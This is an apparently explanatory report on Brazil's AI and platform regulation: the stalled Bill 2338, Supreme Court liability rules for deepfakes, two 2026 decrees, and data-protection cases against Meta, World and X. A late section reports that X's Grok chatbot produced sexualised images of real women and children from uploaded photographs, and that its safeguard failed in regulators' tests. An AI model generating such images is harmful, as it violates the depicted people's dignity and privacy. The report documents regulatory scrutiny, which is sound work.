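Opponents repeatedly claimed in 2025 that regulation would harm innovation, but Rodrigues and colleagues' account of the hearings includes no figures to support this. In their view, democratic and balanced regulation shows no sign of harming innovation, though they also give no figures.

The closest evidence comes from Europe. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture capital deals in EU technology firms fell relative to American ones after the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, took effect in 2018. So compliance costs can hurt young companies, at least for a while. The comparison is loose, though, because the GDPR applies to nearly everyone who handles personal data, whereas the heavy duties in Bill 2338 apply to listed uses. Brazilian companies have also already adapted to a law modelled on the GDPR.

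The threat to invest elsewhere is also a weak argument against rules on how AI is used. A firm that sells hiring software to Brazilian employers would have the same duties whether its servers were in São Paulo or Virginia. It could leave the Brazilian market, but an impact assessment is a small burden compared with losing access to more than 200 million people.

Paying for training data is different because a developer can train a model anywhere. If the duty covered only training in Brazil, foreign developers would train abroad and Brazilian developers would bear most of the cost. This is the strongest version of the investment argument, and it applies to one section of the bill.

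Data centres, which dominate the political talk about investment, depend much more on electricity and taxes. Ribeiro seems to agree. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that he asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on data-centre incentives and ruled out adding those incentives to the AI bill.

### Why the president sent a second bill

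On 8 December 2025 Lula sent Congress PL 6237/2025, a bill that deals only with supervision. It would establish the SIA, the network of regulators that Bill 2338 also describes, with the ANPD as coordinator. IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026), a proposal at the bar institute to examine the president's message, gives the SIA's full name as the National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance of AI. The Senate's version of the name did not include "Development".

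The duplication has a constitutional explanation. Article 61 of the Constitution reserves certain bills for the president, including those that create federal executive bodies, and the Supreme Court has extended this to bills that give such bodies new tasks. In Theme 917, decided in 2016, it held that legislators may pass laws that cost the executive money as long as they do not deal with the structure of its bodies, their duties or the status of civil servants. A senator proposed the AI bill, and its chapter on the SIA gives federal agencies new duties. A fined company could therefore argue that the supervisory system was void from the start, even if the president had signed the bill, because the Court does not accept that a signature cures this defect.

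The risk seems real because the Senate's chapter would give the ANPD powers over AI that it does not have now, though the chapter's defenders could answer that it creates no new agency and only coordinates existing ones.

Brazil faced a similar problem with the LGPD. In August 2018 President Michel Temer signed the law but vetoed the part that created the ANPD, on the ground that Congress could not propose it. He then created the agency by provisional measure in December. Fixing the defect this way also gave the executive a chance to change other parts of the law. The same measure removed human review from Article 20, and that change took effect before Congress had voted on it.

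Lula's bill, PL 6237, avoids a repeat, but Congress now has to pass two bills together. If it passed Bill 2338 without its SIA chapter and left PL 6237 pending, companies would have duties but no supervisor with a clear mandate.

### Narrower bills and sector rules

On 1 October 2026, the Chamber had 37 other proposals attached to Bill 2338, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber considers attached bills together with the main one, and the rapporteur has to recommend accepting or rejecting each of them.

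Other bills are moving separately. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on the rights of consumers who deal with AI. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill would require transparency and audits against algorithmic discrimination, let people have their data deleted, and guarantee human review of automated decisions. It would thus restore to consumers the right to human review that Bolsonaro's 2019 veto removed. This would help people refused a loan, but probably not those refused a job. Committee approval is also an early step. PL 6706/2025 deals with the data that AI systems use, and PL 846/2026 would set rules for AI in the public sector.

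Separate bills on parts of the subject each face less opposition than Bill 2338, but together they would cover less. None would clearly require a developer to study its system's effects on rights before selling it to a hospital.

Regulators have also acted without waiting for Congress. A Federal Council of Medicine resolution, listed by TozziniFreire as in force since August 2026, leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor and bars AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, requires operators to follow eight principles for AI, including non-discrimination and explainability. The ANPD is running supervised trials with three companies. These rules already protect some people, but they probably also reduce the pressure on deputies to pass the bill, because the sectors with the most organised professions are getting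 rules without a vote in Congress.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Lula won the presidential runoff on 25 October 2026 with 51.79% of the valid votes, against 48.21% for Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son. Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026) reports that Lula promised to work with the conservative Congress that voters had elected and stressed the need for stronger digital regulation. Bolsonaro called for the election to be annulled. Three days after the vote, Motta said he had not yet discussed priorities for the rest of the year with the government, according to the headline of Jornal de Brasília's *Ainda não discuti com o governo sobre prioridades* (2026).

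At the start of December, the Chamber passed a different digital regulation bill, on digital markets. It gives the competition agency Cade more power over large platforms and puts new obligations on companies of "systemic relevance" (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). Motta stressed that the text expressly forbids any interference in content moderation or free expression (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*).

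This vote casts some doubt on the popular explanation that lobbying by big technology companies blocked the AI bill (Bill 2338). Those companies had at least as much to lose from the digital markets bill, which passed. The AI bill probably fared worse because it has more opponents. The markets bill targets a handful of very large platforms, while the AI bill would put duties on banks, hospitals, employers and software firms across the country and make some of them pay publishers too.

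The Chamber has set aside the weeks before its recess begins in late December for intensive voting. Jornal de Brasília's *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (2026) lists the budget and big-tech regulation as the bills the push was meant to unblock. A vote on the AI bill this year looks very unlikely.

The four-year legislature ends on 31 January 2027, but Bill 2338 will carry over. The Chamber's rules shelve most unfinished bills by deputies at the end of a legislature, though their authors can ask for them back. Bills from the Senate or the president are exempt, so PL 6237 will carry over too. If a deputy wrote the consumer bill, its author may need to ask for it back.

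Ribeiro's position is less secure, because temporary committees end with the legislature. The new Chamber will elect a Speaker in February, who will have to decide whether to set up another special committee, and a new rapporteur could start the report again. Two-thirds of the Senate's seats were also on the ballot in October, so the Chamber will have to reach a deal with many senators who have never voted on the bill.

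## When are platforms liable for AI-generated content in Brazil?

While Bill 2338 is pending in the Chamber of Deputies, a platform's liability for a deepfake depends on the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, as the Supreme Court reinterpreted it in 2025 and 2026. The Court's rules barely mention AI. They apply to application providers, the legal term for companies that run social networks, search engines and apps. Liability depends on the kind of illegality and how the content spread, so a platform can face very different liability for two equally convincing deepfakes.

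### The court-order rule and two old quarrels

Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, a platform owed damages for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. It could still delete posts on its own initiative. Congress wrote in the article that the rule was meant to protect free expression and prevent censorship. A company that risked paying for every unlawful post would probably delete many lawful ones to be safe.

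In 2007 a Brazilian judge took the heavy-handed step of blocking YouTube across the country because of one intimate video of a television presenter. The free-expression organisation ARTIGO 19 (named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not the Brazilian article) counts this episode among the origins of the Marco Civil. Article 19 of the Marco Civil was a middle course compared with the broad immunity that platforms enjoy in the United States, as Cortez and Pilati (2026) point out in *O entendimento do STF sobre os Temas 533 e 987*. The law also had an exception from the start in Article 21, under which a platform that ignored a victim's own notice about private nude or sexual images could be liable without a court order.

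Neither of the two cases that reached the Supreme Court involved AI. In Theme 987, somebody created a fake Facebook profile in the name of a person who had no account and used it to insult others. Facebook ignored a complaint made through its reporting tool, then deleted the profile when a court ordered it to. An appeal court still awarded damages, holding that Facebook should have acted on the complaint. In Theme 533, users of Orkut, Google's former social network, set up a community to mock a teacher, calling her "ugly" and "unbearable". Orkut refused to remove it, and the courts ordered Google to take it down and pay compensation. Both companies appealed, arguing that they had obeyed the court orders, which was all Article 19 required.

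### Eight votes to three

On 26 June 2025 the Court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional. According to the Court's own summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, the majority found that the article gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Because the problem was what Congress had left out, the Court kept the article but narrowed its reach until Congress passes a new law.

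The thesis describes the article as "progressively" unconstitutional, meaning that a rule acceptable in 2014 became inadequate as the internet changed. Cortez and Pilati write that content now spreads faster than a judge can act, and that platforms no longer resemble neutral carriers because they rank posts and sell promotion. They add that the people who suffer most from online abuse are often those least able to hire a lawyer.

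The argument about speed also applies to defamation, because a defamatory video does its damage before a judge can see it. The Court nevertheless kept the court-order rule for defamation, to protect criticism that its targets find uncomfortable.

Justices André Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Kassio Nunes Marques dissented. Fachin thought requiring a court order was the proper way to reconcile free speech with liability, and doubted that judges should redesign platform regulation. Nunes Marques thought the person who posted the content was mainly responsible and that any change should come from Congress. Mendonça also defended the article's validity, and his opinion prevailed in the teacher's case, where Google did not have to pay.

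### The rules since June 2026

On 17 June 2026, the Court decided thirteen motions to clarify its ruling and declared the judgment final. *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), a bulletin of the federal appeal court TRF6, reproduces the final text, which Justice Dias Toffoli drafted. The text creates four main routes to liability.

| Content | When the platform is liable | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
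| Offences against someone's honour | It disobeys a court order | It obeyed |
| Other crimes and unlawful acts, and fake accounts | It leaves the content up after a notice | Reasonable doubt about illegality, after a careful review |
| Illegal content in paid adverts and boosted posts, or spread by artificial means | No notice needed, because the law presumes fault | It acted diligently and removed the content in reasonable time |
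| Listed grave crimes, on a mass scale | Its prevention or removal breaks down; no notice needed | Its measures were adequate |

Notice and removal, formerly the exception for intimate images, is now the general rule. After a notice, the platform shares full liability with the person who posted the content, whereas under Article 21 it had only secondary liability. This matters for anonymous deepfakes because the platform may be the only defendant the victim can find. The Court did not specify who may send a notice, what it must contain or how quickly the platform must respond.

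The duty of care covers a closed list: certain crimes against democracy; terrorism; inducing suicide or self-harm; incitement to discrimination; crimes against women because of their sex; sexual crimes against vulnerable people and serious crimes against children; and human trafficking. The list does not include fraud. A platform is liable for "systemic failure", which means failing to take adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. A single post that slips through is not enough to establish systemic failure, though the platform must still respond to a notice about it. Measures are adequate if they offer the highest level of safety that current technology allows for that type of service. The standard should therefore rise as tools for detecting synthetic media improve, so a platform that keeps using an old detector could fall below it.

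The court-order rule still applies to email, closed video meetings, private messages and other services that do not interfere with the flow of information. The consumer code governs the liability of online marketplaces. Electoral law and the Superior Electoral Court's rules take priority in campaigns.

### What the clarification changed

Several changes helped the platforms. The Court added a reasonable-doubt defence, which Justice Flávio Dino voted against. For adverts and artificial spread, the Court replaced a "presumption of responsibility" with a presumption of fault that the platform can rebut, which fits better with the thesis's rule against strict liability. The court-order rule for offences against honour now covers civil wrongs as well as crimes.

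The change most relevant to AI concerns the wording of the 2025 text, which presumed responsibility for content spread by an "artificial distribution network (chatbot or robots)". ARTIGO 19 found that this phrase could refer to text and images produced by systems such as ChatGPT, to recommendation algorithms, or to automated accounts that repost content, which it thought most plausible. The first reading would have created a national liability rule for generative AI in a case about Orkut.

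The Court now refers to "artificial mechanisms" for the inorganic spread of illegal content. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the new wording avoids suggesting that automation is unlawful in itself. The wording also removes the best textual argument for applying the presumption to whatever a chatbot writes. The presumption now clearly depends on how content spreads, so it covers a handmade fake pushed through ten thousand bot accounts but not a synthetic video that one user posts once.

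The ruling applies from 5 August 2025, including to older content that stayed online after that date. Platforms had 60 days from 18 June 2026, or until mid-August, to implement the duty of care.

### The two decrees

President Lula signed two decrees on 20 May 2026, before the Court had finished, and they took effect on 20 July. The Court's ruling did not bind the public administration, so without the decrees no agency would have had a clear duty to enforce the Court's rules.

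Decree 12.975, published in the official gazette (Diário Oficial da União, 2026), allows the ANPD to regulate, inspect and investigate platforms, and to judge through regular supervision whether a systemic failure has occurred. A platform is in systemic failure if it cannot prove it had adequate measures. But the ANPD may not tell a platform to moderate an individual post, or penalise it solely for keeping or removing one. Without these limits, the agency could have become a censor.

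Decree 12.975 also sets out the procedure that the Court left open. A valid notice must identify the content, the suspected illegality and the sender. The platform must give reasons for its decision and explain how to contest it. When judging a post, it must consider context, including satire, parody, criticism, and religious or educational purposes.

The decree may be harder to enforce than it appears. It contains no fines of its own and relies on three statutes: the Marco Civil, the LGPD and a 2025 law on children online. The Marco Civil's fines of up to 10% of revenue in Brazil apply to breaches of its articles on data and records, not to moderation failures. If the ANPD fined a company over terrorist videos, the company could reasonably argue that no statute authorised the fine.

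*Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026) covers online violence against women. It defines intimate content to include nudity or sexualised material produced wholly or partly by an AI system. Platforms must remove such content within two hours of a notice from the victim or her representative, who may be a lawyer, the police, a prosecutor or a public defender. Until the ANPD issues rules, platforms have six hours to deal with manifestly illegal content that amounts to listed crimes or unlawful acts against women, and 24 hours for other online violence against them. The decree also bans application providers from using AI to generate or alter intimate content of another person.

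The decrees still contain the presumption of responsibility that the Court has since abandoned. BMA's *Novas regras do Marco Civil da Internet entram em vigor* (2026), a law firm's guide, even describes the liability for adverts as strict. That seems wrong, because the decree lets the platform avoid liability by proving diligence.

### A deepfaked doctor in a paid advert

Suppose a fraudster pays a social network to show a video in which a well-known cardiologist appears to recommend a pill as a cure for high blood pressure. The cardiologist never recorded it. A patient buys the pills, stops taking real medicine and has a stroke.

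This is the easiest case for the victims because the platform sold the advertising space. The law therefore presumes the platform's fault, even if neither the patient nor the doctor complained first. The platform can avoid liability by proving that it acted diligently and took the advert down in reasonable time, which the Court did not define. A company that approved the video and let it run for three weeks would struggle to prove this, while one that caught it within an hour might well succeed.

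The decree requires platforms to take measures against selling adverts for illegal content. It also makes proof easier by requiring them to keep records of each advert and advertiser for a year after the campaign ends. Consumer protection bodies can issue notices demanding the removal of misleading or fraudulent advertising.

The platform would have a weak defence if it argued that the doctor is really complaining about her reputation and that offences against honour require a court order. The video is also a fraud and an unauthorised use of her face, and ARTIGO 19 observes that the presumption depends on how the content circulated, not on which law it broke.

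If the fraudster posts the same video without paying or using bots, the platform is no longer presumed liable. Fraud is also not on the list of grave crimes, so the platform can wait for a notice before acting, and the patient may have bought the pills by then.

### A fake confession

Suppose an ordinary user posts a recording in which a cloned voice makes a school's head teacher seem to admit stealing money meant for pupils' lunches.

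A recording that falsely accuses someone of theft is an offence against honour, so the platform hosting it is liable only if it disobeys a court order to remove it. The platform may remove the recording after a complaint but doesn't have to. Once a judge has found the recording offensive, every social network, including those not party to the lawsuit, must delete identical copies after a simple notice.

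The word "identical" is a problem because anyone with a voice-cloning tool can produce the same confession with different words or background noise in a few minutes, and the platform can argue that each version needs its own order. The ANPD or the courts could read the word more broadly, but platforms would then have to judge which recordings carry the same accusation, and the Court wanted to leave that judgement to judges.

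The court-order rule fits this case badly in one respect, because the Court kept it to protect harsh criticism, like the insults in the teacher's case, and a forged confession is not criticism. But the platform cannot easily tell that the recording is forged. If a notice were enough to require removal, a head teacher who really had stolen the money could have a genuine recording taken down by calling it a deepfake. A judge can order an expert examination and hear both sides. That seems a good reason to keep the rule for recordings whose authenticity is in dispute, even though justice will sometimes be slow.

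Victims will look for ways to avoid needing a court order. If the recording came from a fake account in the head teacher's name, a notice would be enough. He could also base his claim on the misuse of his voice, which the law protects separately from his reputation, though courts may reject this argument when the harm is obviously reputational. A woman in his position might have another route, because Decree 12.976 covers psychological violence against women, including when the aggressor uses AI to alter the victim's image or voice.

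### A fake nude that a user posts

A man uploads a colleague's holiday photo to an app that generates a nude image of her, then posts the image on a social network.

Before 2026 a platform could have argued that Article 21 did not apply, because it covers private scenes and their participants, and nobody had taken part in this scene. The decree's definition rules out that argument. Once she notifies the platform, it has two hours to remove the image from the whole service. It must also mark the file digitally so that it can block new uploads automatically, a process the ANPD is to regulate. If the platform does nothing, it becomes jointly liable with the man for her loss.

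For other notices, the decree lets platforms keep content up when they have a reasonable doubt. The article on intimate images has no such defence, although platforms can still raise reasonable doubt against a claim for damages under the Court's thesis. The omission is sensible for nude photographs, but the definition of intimate content also includes written text with a "sexualising context". Two hours is very little time to decide whether a passage in a memoir or a news report about harassment meets that definition.

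If thousands of such images circulate and the platform has no working filter, victims can also allege systemic failure, because the list of grave crimes includes distributing nude images without consent. That claim requires no notice to the platform. The Court's thesis applies the court-order rule to private chats, although the decree's article on intimate images does not expressly exempt messaging.

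Nothing in that article limits it to women, but the decree as a whole is about protecting women, so a man in the same position would be safer relying on Article 21 and the Court's general rule.

### An image from the platform's own chatbot

In the last case, the man asks the social network's built-in chatbot, instead of an outside app, to undress his colleague, and the chatbot produces the image and publishes it in a reply. This resembles the complaints about Grok, X's chatbot, that led regulators to act in early 2026.

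Both Article 19 and the Court's thesis concern damage from content "generated by third parties", so whether either applies depends on who generated the image. The platform would argue that the user is the author because he chose the victim and gave the instruction, and that the chatbot is only an elaborate photo editor. But the user supplied only a photograph and one sentence. The company chose the training data, decided which requests to refuse, ran the model on its own computers and published the result from its own account, which suggests that the user is not the author.

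The output is better read as the platform's own content, at least when the model supplies most of it. Ordinary liability law then applies, and the platform cannot rely on the notice requirement or the reasonable-doubt defence. The consumer code treats every victim of a harmful defect as a consumer, so the colleague could rely on its no-fault rule without having used the chatbot. The court would first have to accept that a chatbot that digitally undresses people is defective. The thesis excludes strict liability only in cases it governs, so that exclusion would not help the platform.

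This contrasts oddly with the fake confession. If a user writes that the head teacher is a thief, the platform may wait for a court order before acting, but the company could owe damages at once if its own chatbot writes the same sentence. The difference is defensible, because the exception for honour exists to protect people's criticism, and a model's invented accusation expresses nobody's opinion. But many cases will be mixed. A user who dictates a defamatory text and asks the model only to correct the grammar looks like the author. A search engine's summary of a false article that somebody else wrote is much harder to classify, since the falsehood came from a third party and the wording from the company.

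For intimate images, Decree 12.976 makes much of this argument unnecessary. Its ban applies when the service generates the image, even if nobody posts it. The ban doesn't cover someone who runs an open model on a home computer, because no application provider is involved. AI services must have safeguards that identify and block requests for such images, though the safeguards may vary with a service's traffic and risk. The ANPD held a consultation on how to implement the decree from 30 June to 17 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Agency opened consultation on implementation framework of obligations* (2026).

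The ban's purpose deserves a firmer legal basis. A presidential decree may only implement statutes, and the Marco Civil contains no rule on what providers themselves generate. The government can reasonably answer that the Penal Code already makes it a crime to create a montage that puts a person in an intimate nude scene, so the decree only spells out what a lawful service must refuse to do. Still, a statute would be safer. ARTIGO 19 thought Congress should settle liability for generative AI through Bill 2338, but the Senate's text would change little for this victim beyond easing her burden of proof.

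### Will platforms delete too much?

ARTIGO 19 mainly objects that the 2025 ruling rewards platforms for deleting posts. A platform risks a lawsuit if it keeps a lawful but controversial post, but risks little if it removes it. Under the duty of care, a user whose post a judge restores cannot claim compensation. Organised groups could send large numbers of notices against campaigners for abortion rights, for example. Platforms will rely on software to sort the notices. Software handles irony badly, although 2026 models are much better at context than the filters tested in most of the older research.

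Another part of the objection is that moderators with a two-hour deadline can hardly be expected to judge the limits of free speech consistently when Brazilian judges disagree about them. ARTIGO 19 cites research from the FGV law school showing that Supreme Court justices read the same landmark press-freedom ruling in different ways.

The clarification partly addressed this. The Court adopted a defence, which ARTIGO 19 had requested, for platforms that keep a post up on a reasonable reading of the law. ARTIGO 19 had wanted such platforms to be liable only if they later disobeyed a court order, but the Court did not go that far. Users can now also ask a judge to block a removal under the duty of care before it happens. CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos. 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* (2026), a statement by Brazil's multi-stakeholder internet committee, goes further and concludes that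 the decrees pose no risk to free expression, because removal must follow clear criteria and users can contest it.

The procedures may not prevent wrongful removals, because they help only people who notice a removal and appeal, and they don't change what each mistake costs the platform. *Intermediary Liability in Brazil* (Alimonti, 2026), an Electronic Frontier Foundation analysis written after the clarification, still warns of incentives to remove protected speech. The annual transparency reports that the Court requires could show whether this warning is right if they include how many removals platforms reverse on appeal. The thesis requires figures on notices and adverts but does not mention reversals.

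The rules may also place the heaviest burden on the services least responsible for the problem. ARTIGO 19 pointed out that "application provider" covers non-profit encyclopedias and software archives as well as giant social networks. The Court has since exempted services that don't interfere with the flow of information, and the ANPD may set lighter duties for small companies. ABLE, an association, still asked a court in July 2026 to suspend the decrees. *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação* (Costa, 2026) reports its argument that the government issued the decrees without an impact analysis and that they could drive small platforms out of the market.

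### Who should have written these rules?

The separation-of-powers objection is that the Court replaced a choice Congress made in 2014. The Court's thesis has fourteen items and obliges companies to publish annual reports, open complaint channels and keep a legal representative in Brazil. ARTIGO 19 calls it a true regulation of platforms, written by an institution without the means to make public policy. Congress had also considered the subject more recently, when the Senate passed a platform bill, PL 2630/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies rewrote and then took off its agenda after heavy lobbying.

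Cortez and Pilati reply that the Court did not take over the legislature's role. They argue that it identified a gap in the protection that the Constitution demands, set minimum standards and left the definitive answer to Congress. In its thesis, the Court does expressly ask Congress for a new law. But the thesis is detailed for a set of minimum standards, and their argument justifies the core finding, that victims of grave crimes needed more protection, better than it justifies the list of corporate duties.

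The decrees prompt the same objection, this time against the president. Baker McKenzie (2026) identifies several points where they go beyond the Court's ruling, including a duty to retain more detailed connection data and the removal of misleading adverts on notice alone. The government also set the removal deadlines itself. CGI.br considers the decrees a legitimate way to implement the judgment, and the Court's June text confirms that the president may regulate the matter within his constitutional powers. That does not validate every article, so the ban on generating intimate images could still face a challenge.

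Some supporters make a more practical case. In *O Tecnobrega da regulação de plataformas*, a TecMundo column, Rená (2026) regards the ANPD as the best available arbiter for now because, in his view, Congress is deliberately failing to act. His argument depends on the arrangement being temporary, and Congress can end it by passing a law. Congress's options are limited, though, because a law that simply restored Article 19 would return to the same Court that has already found that article insufficient.

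## How have data protection regulators used existing law against AI companies?

While Brazil's Congress debated Bill 2338, the country's data protection agency, the ANPD, used the existing data protection law, the LGPD, against AI companies. It ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, World to stop paying people for iris scans, and X to stop its chatbot from producing sexual images of real people. Colombia's regulator shut down World's operations there.

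### How an ANPD case runs

The LGPD and a regulation that the ANPD adopted in 2021 set out the stages. Few cases go through all of them.

1. Someone complains, or the agency notices a problem itself. Consumer groups and members of Congress write to the agency directly, without trying the company first as individuals must.
2. Inspectors question the company and sometimes test the product. They write a technical note with the facts, the articles of the law that they think the company has breached, and a proposal.
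3. If waiting could cause serious harm, the ANPD issues a preventive measure. Brazil's general law on administrative procedure allows urgent orders before the company has had its say, provided the agency gives reasons. The ANPD can add a daily fine for disobedience.
4. The company can ask the agency to reconsider, and can offer a compliance plan, which is a list of changes with deadlines. If the ANPD approves the plan, it may lift the order.
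5. If inspectors want to punish a breach, they issue an infraction notice, which opens a sanctioning case. The company defends itself, a unit of the agency decides, and the company has ten business days to appeal to the board of directors.

The ANPD can impose penalties only at the last stage of its process. In 2024 it took an average of 609 days to go from the infraction notice to a first decision, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). An AI developer can train several generations of models in that time, and nobody can reliably remove the influence of one person's data from a trained model. For AI, preventive measures therefore probably matter more than fines.

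### Meta and the posts of Brazilians

On 26 June 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, brought in a new privacy policy that let it train generative AI on what people had posted publicly, including photographs and captions. Idec, a consumer organisation, complained to the authorities. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend that part of the policy in Brazil and to stop using personal data for this purpose in all its products, or face a fine of R$50,000 for each day it did not comply.

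Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons are good enough and people could reasonably expect the use. The ANPD objected that the LGPD does not offer this ground for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinion, and a decade of someone's posts contains a lot of such data. It also doubted that people who had posted for friends and family could have expected Meta to train a chatbot on their posts. It criticised Meta for explaining the change poorly, making the objection form hard to reach, and taking no special care with children's data.

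Meta called the order a step backwards for innovation, and in mid-July it switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil. After negotiations with Meta, the ANPD accepted a compliance plan on 30 August and lifted the suspension. Meta agreed to tell users about the training by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and open the form to people without accounts. It also had to exclude the data of under-18s from training until the agency decided how to handle it.

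So Meta kept the legal basis it had wanted from the start. The order gave Brazilians proper notice and an easier way to opt out, but Meta could still use their posts by default, and most people never fill in objection forms. Meta could reasonably argue that requiring consent from more than a hundred million people would have amounted to a ban, and that a model trained without Brazilian posts would know less about Brazil. The first point is probably right, since few people usually opt in to this kind of request. But neither point answers the ANPD's objection about the legality of using sensitive data. The plan did not fully resolve that objection either, because Meta has no dependable way to separate sensitive posts from the rest.

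The daily fine is unlikely to have put much pressure on Meta. At R$50,000 a day, it would have taken 1,000 days to reach the LGPD's R$50 million ceiling, which also applies to daily fines. The suspension itself presumably did more harm, because it delayed a product in one of Meta's biggest markets.

### World and the price of an iris

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded World, a project known as Worldcoin until October 2024. Its premise is that AI will make it impossible to tell people from bots online, so everyone will need a way to prove they are human. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's irises. Software then turns the picture into a code and compares it with earlier codes so that nobody can register twice. People who agreed to be scanned received cryptocurrency, worth a few hundred reais in Brazil. Tools for Humanity, the company behind the project, began scanning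 in São Paulo in November 2024.

The ANPD opened an inspection that same month. On 24 January 2025 it ordered the company to stop offering cryptocurrency or any other payment for scans. Biometric data is sensitive under the LGPD, and World relied on consent, which the law requires to be free, informed and specific. The agency reasoned that payment could distort people's choice, especially if they badly needed the money. It also gave weight to the fact that people could not have their biometric data deleted afterwards, so withdrawing consent would achieve little.

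The company lost its appeal on 11 February, then paused its scans in Brazil. In March the directors refused to reconsider and set a daily fine of R$50,000 if payments resumed.

Tools for Humanity argued that no one could trace a code to a person, because it kept no pictures and split each code into fragments held by several institutions. These measures reduce the damage from a leak, but they do not clearly take the codes outside data protection law, because the system is designed to recognise an eye it has scanned before.

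The argument about payment is more evenly balanced. Market researchers pay people for their opinions, and this isn't generally considered coercion. But Brazil, with few exceptions, forbids paying people to take part in medical research, for much the same reason that the ANPD gave, and an iris is harder to change than an opinion. However, the order still allows unpaid scans, so the people the ANPD wanted to protect face the same risk without the money if they still choose to be scanned.

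Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, which handles competition, consumer protection and personal data, brought charges against World in August 2024. In early October 2025 it ordered World to close its operation in the country immediately and permanently and to delete the sensitive data it had collected there. Colombia's 2012 data protection law provides for that sanction when an operation involves sensitive data. Brazil's LGPD would have required a lighter sanction first, so much of the difference in outcome comes from the two statutes.

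Authorities elsewhere have also acted against World. Kenya suspended the company's scans in August 2023, and Spain and Portugal did so in March 2024. The province of Buenos Aires fined the company under consumer law for abusive contract terms.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

In early January 2026, X users found that they could have Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, edit photographs of women posted there to show them in bikinis or less. The edited images appeared publicly on X. The federal deputy Erika Hilton, Idec, the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana and the presidency's digital policy office complained to the ANPD.

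The agency's inspectors were already testing Grok. In its technical note of 20 January, ANPD (2026) describes tests on two websites between 9 and 16 January, using photographs of a member of staff and no images of minors. When the inspectors asked for nudes of a named person without supplying a picture, Grok blurred the result, blocked the download and would not remove the blur. When they uploaded a real photograph, it produced an image of the person in different clothes and a sexual setting. The safeguard therefore failed in the situation most victims faced. The note does not record which site produced that image, a gap X's lawyers could use.

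In an older inspection of the use of X posts to train Grok, however, X had told the agency that its safety team rated the overall risks as minimal. The safeguards it described covered only text.

On 20 January the ANPD acted together with the Federal Prosecution Service (MPF) and Senacon, the Justice Ministry's consumer secretariat. They recommended that X:

- stop Grok at once from producing sexualised images, video or audio of minors, or of identifiable adults without their permission, in every version and payment plan;
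- set up a procedure within 30 days to find and delete the images already on the network;
- enforce its own rules by permanently suspending the accounts responsible, and prove it in monthly reports;
- give victims a working complaints channel;
- write an impact report on how Grok processes personal data to make synthetic content.

X had until 27 January to reply. A recommendation is not binding, but the signatories listed the sanctions they could seek if X ignored it. Together they had a wider range of sanctions than any one of them had alone, because prosecutors can bring a public civil action, Senacon can punish a company under the consumer code, and the ANPD can restrict the use of data.

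MPF, Senacon and ANPD also argued against the defence that X merely hosts what its users make. They called X a co-author of the images, alongside the users who gave the instructions. If a court disagreed, they would rely instead on the duty of care the Supreme Court established for crimes against women and children.

X reported some measures, and on 11 February the three bodies rejected them as insufficient. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026), X had sent no evidence, technical documents or monitoring tools to show that its changes worked, and preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still producing the images. The ANPD and Senacon ordered X to fix the tool immediately and to submit documents within five business days proving that the fix worked. The prosecutors required monthly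 reports with the number of posts removed and accounts suspended.

The case then slowed, and the inspection was still open in August 2026, when the ANPD began a wider check of AI services. The agency left Grok out of that check because it was already under inspection. By then Decree 12.976 had banned services from generating such images, which made it much easier for the agency to argue that Grok's feature was unlawful.

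The ANPD took six days to stop Meta's privacy policy, but it took four weeks after receiving Hilton's complaint to issue a binding order about sexual images of real people, some of them children. Malaysia and Indonesia had already restricted access to Grok in January. The technical note proposed joint action, with an order by the ANPD alone as the alternative. That may be one reason the binding order took longer, since a text that three institutions can sign tends to be milder than one that a single agency writes. Joint action did bring in the consumer code and the prosecutors' power to sue, but that was probably not worth a three-week delay to the women in the pictures.

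### Is a fake picture of a real person personal data?

The ANPD could act against Grok only if the LGPD covered the images. The ANPD reasons in its note that the law does cover them. The law defines personal data as information related to an identified or identifiable person, and a synthetic picture in which people can recognise somebody relates to that person, even though the scene never happened. Making the picture is therefore "processing", and X needs a legal ground for it. If the process uses biometric data, the result is sensitive data and fewer grounds are available.

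In ANPD's view, X had no such legal ground. A woman who posts a holiday photograph makes it public for her own purposes, and the LGPD does not let others use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. ANPD also argued from good faith that, because X's rules prohibited fake nudes, people could legitimately expect X's own tool not to produce them. The law also requires any processing of children's data to serve their best interests.

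This reading protects victims who have never used X, and it applies when Grok makes the image, whether or not anybody posts it. Platform liability law does not easily provide either protection.

It seems clear that a fake can contain information about a person even though it is false. The LGPD gives people a right to correct inaccurate data about themselves, which would make no sense if false data fell outside the law.

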